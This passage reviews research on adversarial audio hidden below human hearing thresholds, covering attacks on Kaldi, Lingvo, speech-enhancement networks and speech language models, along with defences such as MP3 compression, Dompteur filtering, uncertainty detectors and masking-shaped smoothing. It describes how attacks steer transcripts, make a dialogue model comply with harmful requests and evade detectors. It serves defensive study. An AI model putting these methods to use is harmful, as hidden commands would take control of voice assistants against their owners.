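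Success rates of 100% on Lingvo and 91% to 98% on Kaldi don't show that fully neural recognisers are easier to attack. Qin and colleagues write that differences between the systems rule out a direct comparison. The attacks' different priorities alone could explain the gap, since the attack on Kaldi also succeeded on all 50 speech recordings in the 2021 re-run when it used no hearing threshold.

The targets differed too, this time making the attack on Kaldi easier. The two examples that Qin and colleagues print each put 16 words into a recording of 23 or 24 words. If the speakers talk at about 10 phones per second, like the one in the airline recording, the targets have about 7 phones per second. Schönherr and colleagues excluded any pair above 6 phones per second from their 98% experiment.

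### Networks that output speech

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) adapted the scaled gradient from the Kaldi attack to make speech-enhancement networks output a different sentence. These networks are a useful test of the idea because they use no hidden Markov model, alignment or text. Schönherr also led the 2018 study.

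They paired 100 noisy recordings with 100 clean recordings of other sentences, tested tolerances of 0, 10, 20 and 40 decibels, and separately capped the perturbation's total energy. Five versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then transcribed the output, and the team measured the word error rate against the target.

With no limits on the perturbation, the attack on a network that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech had a WER of 2%, but the perturbation had about twice as much energy as the recording. With a fixed energy cap, the WER was 20% at tolerances of 40 and 20 decibels and 137% at 0. On Kaldi, the WER was 138% at a tolerance of 0 after 500 steps. The last two figures are close by coincidence, but the failure at strict thresholds is not limited to hybrid recognisers. Makarov and colleagues ran only 150 steps, so a longer attack might have done better at 0.

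The energy cap mattered as well. These results are for a tolerance of 20 decibels:

| Energy cap | WER against the target | POLQA, altered against original recording | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117% | 4.59 | 32.5 dB |
| 10 | 20% | 3.19 | 12.9 dB |
| None | 23% | 2.40 | 7.7 dB |

At the lowest cap, POLQA predicts that the altered recording sounds almost like the original, but the attack fails. At a cap of 10, the attack mostly works, but the predicted quality drops noticeably. The original recordings already contained background noise, which should have helped hide the perturbation. The study had no listening test.

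A diffusion model, which builds its output in many small steps with fresh random noise at each, was harder to attack. With the same cap of 10 and tolerance of 20 decibels, the WER was 80%. In a separate test without limits, freezing the random noise cut the WER from 47% to 27%, so part of the model's protection comes from noise the attacker cannot predict.

Under their much stricter limit, 12 decibels below the hearing threshold, Schwarzer and colleagues could reliably turn the output of three of four networks into gibberish, but they had less success making a network output a chosen sentence. Their numerical measures suggested success, yet a listener could barely hear the target sentence. The WER that Makarov and colleagues report is more trustworthy in this respect, because their attack did not optimise for Whisper. The two studies' limits also differ by 32 decibels, which may be why only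 one produced convincing sentences, though the networks and loss functions differed too.

### Current recognisers and speech language models

The highest recent success rates under a masking limit come from Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*. They attacked a model with about 7 billion parameters that listens and talks at the same time, without first producing a transcript of what it hears. With the perturbation clipped to the hearing threshold, they measured these success rates:

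| Attacker's goal | Success |
|---|---|
| Make the model give a chosen response | 91.7% |
| Silence the model | 88.4% |
| Make the model comply with harmful spoken requests | 76.2% |
| Make the model give a chosen response, in simulated rooms | 46.3% |

Training the model on suitably shaped noise reduced the first figure to 8.3%.

The criterion for success here is looser than an exact transcript. Another language model judged the responses, except in the silencing test, where software measured how much speech the attacked model produced. Shamsaie and Modarressi report no listening test of the attacks. Their clipping works on overlapping windows, and combining these into one waveform can raise some bins above the limit again. So the results show that noise limited by a masking constraint can control a modern dialogue model, but not that people would fail to notice it.

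There is less evidence for current recognisers. Protopopov added a masking penalty to the CTC loss for Wav2Vec2, but the result still sounded noisy. Much other recent work uses no hearing model. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) limits the largest sample value, in some tests to 0.02, and describes the result as effectively undetectable to listeners. If samples run from −1 to 1 and a full-scale tone plays at 95 decibels, a limit of 0.02 allows a tone of 61 decibels. The attack places its sound before the speech, so the speech cannot mask it.

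*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) leaves out psychoacoustic hiding for a different reason, citing earlier work in which simple filtering removed it. Its attack instead makes the changes to the audio sound like natural reverberation.

An older experiment suggests why masking can work on such different designs. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) took the parts of a recording that the masking model classed as inaudible and either raised them to the hearing threshold or deleted them, without using gradients or choosing a target sentence. They report that this changed the transcripts of DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's online recogniser, while the recordings still sounded similar to the originals. All three recognisers apparently respond to sound that the model classes as inaudible.

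The same constraint can also protect people from voice cloning. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hinge penalty to hide noise that disrupts cloning, while *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) clips the noise to limits based on the masking threshold.

### What depends on the hybrid design

Forced alignment is the clearest example of an improvement specific to Kaldi. It helped only because the attacker had to fix the timing in advance, a step that an attack on Lingvo doesn't have. The best rate of about 4 target phones per second may also be specific to Kaldi, or even to that particular network, since attacks on Lingvo succeeded with targets that seem denser.

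The conflict between hiding the noise and controlling the output appears in Kaldi, in speech-enhancement networks and, once echoes are involved, in Lingvo. None of these studies attacked a hybrid and a fully neural recogniser with the same recordings, targets and hearing thresholds, so it remains unknown which design is easier to control with noise below the threshold.

An attacker must know the model in both designs, but that knowledge may be easier to get for newer recognisers, because many organisations now start from the same public model and adapt it. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on four such public models and tried them on privately adapted versions in three languages. The average WER against the correct transcript rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. However, these attacks did not use masking, and they only made the transcripts wrong. Making an adapted model output a chosen sentence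 would be harder.

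## Defence experiments

The attack puts as much of its noise as possible in the parts of the sound that an MP3 encoder stores coarsely or drops, so encoding every recording as an MP3 before recognition should disrupt the attack. Schönherr and colleagues tried this on their own altered files in 2018. Kaldi no longer output the target sentence correctly, but it did not recover the original speech either. They published no error rates for the test.

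MP3 encoding only partly protects the owner of a voice assistant. A hidden command to unlock a door fails, but the attacker can still stop the assistant from understanding what someone said. Some of the perturbation probably survived the encoding, especially where the tolerance had let it exceed the hearing threshold. Kaldi's network had also been trained only on uncompressed speech, so MP3 audio differed from its training data.

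### Cleaning the input or retraining on it

A defender can put a filter in front of a trained recogniser. This takes little effort, but the recogniser then receives sound that differs from its training data. Alternatively, the defender can also filter the training recordings and retrain the recogniser, so that it learns to work with filtered sound. Schönherr and colleagues guessed that retraining on MP3 audio would move the weakness into the audible part of the sound without removing it.

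In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues compared both approaches on a fully neural recogniser. They trained one copy on uncompressed speech and three on MP3s of different quality. Their attack was meant only to make the transcripts wrong. They altered the network's input features and then turned them back into sound. The table gives the character error rate for two of the four copies, calculated like the WER but with letters instead of words.

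| Input | Trained on uncompressed speech | Trained on 24 kbit/s MP3s |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 17.8% | 20.2% |
| Altered features | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Altered features turned back into sound | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| The same sound after MP3 compression | 57.4% | 55.3% |

Andronic and colleagues report that errors fell by about a fifth, but more than half of the drop came from turning the features back into sound. MP3 compression removed only about 5 percentage points. It seems to affect adversarial noise in particular, because compressing speech with ordinary white noise at an SNR of 10 decibels raised the error rate from 33% to 51%. The recogniser trained on MP3s was about as easy to attack as the other, which fits the guess that retraining does not remove the weakness. The experiment could not show whether retraining makes the noise more audible, because the attack was not designed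 to hide it.

Cleaning the audio works less well against an attacker who expects it. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner describe attacks on DeepSpeech that survive MP3 compression. They encoded the file at each step but calculated the gradient as if the encoder had left the sound unchanged. The gradient may be wrong at any single step, but the errors average out. Making the attacks survive compression increased the distortion by about 15 decibels, or 32 times the energy.

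In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found that a filter's effectiveness can depend on how well the attacker approximates it. They tested two newer recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and their attacks, too, only spoiled the transcript. When the attacker ignored the filter, MP3 compression cut Whisper's WER from 38% to 20%, and a neural codec, a network that compresses speech into learned codes, cut it to 9%. With wav2vec 2.0, however, MP3 compression did more harm than the attack, raising the WER from 10% to 18%.

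Prescott and colleagues then attacked the neural codecs with Carlini and Wagner's shortcut, and the codecs still seemed to protect both recognisers well. Errors rose substantially when they replaced the shortcut with a smooth approximation of how the codec chooses its codes, which suggests that the codecs had looked strong partly because the shortcut was a poor way to attack them.

### How Dompteur filters sound

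*DOMPTEUR*, the 2021 system by Eisenhofer and colleagues, combines a psychoacoustic filter with retraining. For each frame n and frequency bin k, the software compares the level of the sound, S, with the hearing threshold, H:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, otherwise 1

The software then multiplies the spectrum by M, which deletes every bin where M is 0. The filter margin Φ sets how far above the hearing threshold the deletion reaches. The software also removes everything below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, where speech carries little information. Eisenhofer and colleagues took the thresholds from the MPEG-1 hearing model and trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered recordings.

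In a bin with a hearing threshold of 40 decibels, the rule works like this:

| Sound in the bin | Margin of 0 dB | Margin of 12 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 35 dB | Deleted | Deleted |
| 45 dB | Kept | Deleted |
| 55 dB | Kept | Kept |

The software cannot separate the perturbation from the original recording, so it applies the rule to their sum. If speech fills the bin at 55 decibels, an inaudible perturbation of 38 decibels passes through with it and can raise the level by 1.1 decibels or lower it by 1.3. An attacker can therefore still make some inaudible changes, but the filter removes the faint parts of the recording, where gradient descent tends to make its largest changes.

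### The cost on ordinary speech

A filter that deletes sound may also make the recogniser less accurate. The next table gives the WER against the words spoken for 333 unaltered test sentences from the Wall Street Journal corpus.

| Recogniser | WER |
|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi | 5.90% |
| Kaldi limited to 200–7,000 Hz | 5.55% |
| Dompteur, margin of 0 dB | 6.10% |
| Dompteur, margin of 14 dB | 7.83% |

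A margin of 0 decibels adds almost no errors. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs, so a difference of 0.2 points could be chance. With a margin of 14 decibels, the recogniser makes about a third more errors than plain Kaldi, and this affects every user, whether or not anyone attacks them.

Limiting the frequency range seems to help slightly, though Eisenhofer and colleagues apparently chose the range by its score on these same sentences, which biases the result in its favour. On its own, it is a weak defence. They attacked six versions of Kaldi with different frequency limits and no hearing threshold filter, and the noise was about equally strong in all of them. The attack moved into the remaining frequencies. It failed more often with narrow ranges, succeeding on 11 of 20 recordings at 300 to 3,000 hertz, against 18 of 20 at 300 to 7,000.

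### Does Kaldi use sound that people cannot hear?

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested each recogniser on the kind of input it had not been trained on:

| Test recordings | Plain Kaldi | Dompteur, margin of 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.90% | 6.33% |
| Filtered | 8.74% | 6.10% |

At a margin of 0, the filter deletes only sound that the hearing model classes as inaudible. A recogniser that did not use such sound would do equally well without it. Plain Kaldi made almost 50% more errors after filtering, which suggests that it had learned to use inaudible sound. If so, an attacker can change that sound to affect the transcript without a listener noticing.

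At least part of the rise may have come from the empty bins that deletion leaves, rather than from the loss of the sound that had filled them. The logarithm turns empty bins into extreme values that were rare in plain Kaldi's training data. Replacing the deleted sound with other inaudible sound, instead of silence, would help to separate the two explanations.

Dompteur's WER of 6.10% on filtered speech means that a recogniser can work without nearly all the inaudible sound. Its WER of 6.33% on ordinary speech suggests that this sound has little effect on the retrained recogniser when present.

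### Attackers who know about the filter

The original hiding attack never succeeded against Dompteur, whose filters it does not take into account. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore built a version that passes the gradient back through both filters, setting it to zero in every deleted bin. This version puts no limit on the noise. They used the same 50 speech recordings and target sentence as for the attack on unmodified Kaldi, and again counted a recording as a success if any of four learning rates worked.

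| Filter margin | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 3 dB | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| 13 dB | 2 | −13.7 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 | – |

With a margin of 0, every attack succeeds. The noise is 5.4 decibels stronger than in the hidden attack on plain Kaldi, but only 2.4 decibels stronger than in the unhidden one. Protection comes mainly from the larger margins, which are also the ones that hurt ordinary recognition.

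The introduction to the Dompteur paper says the defence adds 24.33 decibels of noise on average. This is the difference between the average for the hidden attack on plain Kaldi, 8.71 decibels, and the average at a margin of 12, −15.62 decibels. The first average covers 37 recordings and the second only two. Those two attacks succeeded at the two highest learning rates, which also produce a lot of noise on plain Kaldi. At the same rates, the increase is about 15 to 16 decibels over hidden attacks and 4 to 5 over unhidden ones. The 27 successes at a margin of 9 give a more reliable estimate of about 16 decibels over the hidden attack, though the two averages still cover different sets of recordings.

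No attack succeeded at 14 decibels, which is encouraging, but the test covered only 50 recordings and one sentence. If the recordings were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

The attack is also limited because a deleted bin gets no gradient, so the software has no signal that making the bin louder would restore it. Using a smooth approximation of the deletion rule, similar to the one Prescott and colleagues used on codecs, might produce attacks that this one missed. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other recordings, targets or strategies could still succeed.

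Results for music and birdsong follow the same pattern. The informed attack worked on all 50 music recordings at a margin of 0, on 45 at 6 decibels and on 3 at 12. For birdsong, the figures were 50, 31 and 5. At a margin of 0, the noise in the music was 3 decibels weaker than in the unhidden attack on plain Kaldi, so by this measure the attacker did not have to add more noise to overcome the filter.

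### Making attacks audible instead of impossible

Eisenhofer and colleagues aimed to make a hidden command about as noticeable as a spoken one. They did not try to stop every attack, because a recogniser that rejected a recording of the spoken command would also reject its owner. The 355-person listening test partly supports them, because people heard large differences in quality between the recordings.

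They recommend a margin of at least 12 decibels against the strongest attackers and say this adds at least 1.82 percentage points to the word error rate on ordinary speech. They suspect a smaller margin would be enough when the sound must travel through a room, but did not test this.

The approach relies on someone being there to hear the noise. Dompteur still carries out the command, so an attack on an empty house works as well as before. A person at home may blame a bad loudspeaker, as many listeners did in the CommanderSong survey. Eisenhofer and colleagues would ideally like to force the attacker to change the recording so much that people hear the target sentence in it. Dompteur does not achieve that. Successful attacks on it sound noisy, so a listener can tell that something is wrong, but not that the noise contains a command.

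### Detecting an attack from the network's uncertainty

A defender can also look for signs of an attack in the network's scores. An altered recording pushes the network towards states that the original sound does not support, so the scores may be less decisive than usual. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this in a hybrid recogniser with the entropy of the scores in each frame:

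E(t) = −Σ y(t, s) · log y(t, s), summed over the states s

The network has 95 states. If one state has a probability of 0.9 and the other 94 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.78. If the leading state has a probability of only 0.5, the entropy is 2.96. The detector compares the highest entropy in a recording with a normal distribution fitted to 1,000 ordinary recordings, so it needs no examples of attacks.

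Däubener and colleagues measure the entropy detector's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four types of network, the detector scored 0.978 to 0.990 against a stronger perturbation and 0.991 to 0.998 against a weaker one. Detection worked about as well on the ordinary network as on the three types designed to measure their own uncertainty, although those three were harder to attack.

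The system in this experiment recognises only the digits from zero to nine, and its network has two hidden layers of 100 units. The Kaldi system in the hiding study has a far larger vocabulary, and its scores for ordinary speech may be more uncertain. The attack in this experiment also limited the largest sample value and did not use a hearing threshold.

More seriously, Eisenhofer and colleagues object that the detector will probably fail against an attacker who knows about it. Schönherr and Kolossa worked on both papers. The attack that Däubener and colleagues tested did not try to lower the entropy, but doing so need not conflict with the attacker's goal, because the entropy approaches zero as the assigned state's score approaches 1. An attacker could keep optimising after the recogniser has output the target, or add the entropy to the loss, though this would probably require extra noise.

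*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested detectors of adversarial audio on fully neural recognisers. The detectors use properties of the recogniser's output scores, such as their entropy and median, and reached an average AUROC of 0.99 against attacks not designed to evade them. When the attacker also tried to make the scores look normal, the detectors' average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

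The evasion made the files much noisier. For one English recogniser, the average segmental SNR fell from 14.9 to 0.2 decibels. Pizarro and colleagues then filtered out noise and checked whether the transcript changed, which identified attacks with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%. However, they had not designed the attack to evade this second check, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows about the first check but not the second.

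Even a good detector can annoy users with false alarms. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary recordings. At a 1% rate, a device that hears 1,000 genuine commands for every attack would raise ten false alarms per attack.

### Comparing two transcripts

The *WaveGuard* detector from Hussain and colleagues detects attacks only by comparing transcripts. It transcribes a recording before and after altering the sound, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. The alteration usually disrupts a finely tuned perturbation but has little effect on the transcript of genuine speech.

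All five alterations were 99% or 100% accurate at detecting the masked files that Qin and colleagues' method produces for Lingvo. They also recovered the original sentence better from these files than from those of any other attack tested. These results contrast with the 2018 MP3 test on Kaldi and suggest that masked perturbations can be especially fragile.

An informed attacker has to make both transcripts match the target. Hussain and colleagues tested this attack on DeepSpeech, raising the limit on the perturbation until the detector was no more accurate than chance. The table shows the average peak of the perturbation at that point, on the 16-bit scale.

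| Alteration | Peak of the perturbation | Level relative to the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Weakening high and low frequencies | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding samples to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Rebuilding the sound from a model of the vocal tract | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Rebuilding the sound from 80 frequency bands | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

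Simple filtering barely hinders the attacker. The two methods that rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech force the attacker to raise the peak level of the added noise by a factor of about 27 to 30. The informed attacker still succeeds, but with much more noise, as with Dompteur. But peak level is a poor guide to what people hear. Hussain and colleagues did not add a hearing threshold to the informed attack, so a quieter-sounding version may exist. They did not test the detector on Kaldi.

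### Random noise shaped by the masking threshold

Random smoothing runs a model on many copies of an input, each with fresh random noise, and takes the most common output. If that output's lead is large enough, a small deliberate change to the input cannot alter the result. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi proposed a version for the speech dialogue model that their masked attack had controlled in 91.7% of attempts. They train the model on sound with added noise. The noise's average power in each bin follows the masking threshold, so it resembles the disturbance from a hidden attack. They also add noise to the model's internal representation of the sound, and they penalise the model when the noise changes its response.

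The proof applies to a version that takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies each time it is used. If response A wins with a probability of at least p_A, and no other response exceeds p_B, the winner stays the same for any change to the internal representation smaller than

R = (σ / 2) · (z(p_A) − z(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and z is the bell-curve function used to calculate d′. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the statistical bounds are only p_A ≥ 0.9931 and p_B ≤ 0.0069. With σ = 0.25, the radius can therefore be at most 0.25 · 2.46 = 0.616. The guarantee covers 47% of decisions at a radius of 0.5.

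Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that the largest radius corresponds to a perturbation about 26 decibels below the masking threshold, or 1/400 of the energy that the threshold allows. The conversion depends on measurements of how strongly the model's encoder reacts to changes in the sound, so it is not itself proved. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that the proof covers none of their attacks, which ranged from 20 decibels below the threshold to the threshold itself.

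The masking-shaped noise also provably rests on the fewest assumptions about the attacker, given an average power for each bin. The proof does not cover the model's resistance to attack. The random noise almost always exceeds the attacker's limit in at least some bins.

The measured results come from a different version, which uses noise only in training and takes no vote:

| Training | Attacks that forced a chosen response |
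|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7% |
| Ordinary random noise | 41.5% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 19.4% |
| The new method without masking-shaped noise | 14.9% |
| The complete new method | 8.3% |

The complete method works best and reduces a standard measure of speech quality by only 2.3%. Masking-shaped noise adds the last 6.6 percentage points of protection. The method provides most of its protection without this noise, although Shamsaie and Modarressi list the noise among the main causes of the improvement.

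The attackers in these tests knew about the defence, but stronger attacks may be possible. The model rounds its internal representation to a fixed set of codes, and the attack calculated gradients as if this rounding changed nothing. This shortcut worked well enough to control the undefended model, but a more accurate approximation might raise the 8.3%. Prescott and colleagues found a similar shortcut weak against codecs of the same family, though theirs skipped the whole codec, not just the rounding.

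Kaldi has no such codes, so a defender of a hybrid recogniser could use only the masking-shaped noise and the penalty for inconsistent responses. Shamsaie and Modarressi did not test these two together without the noise in the internal representation.
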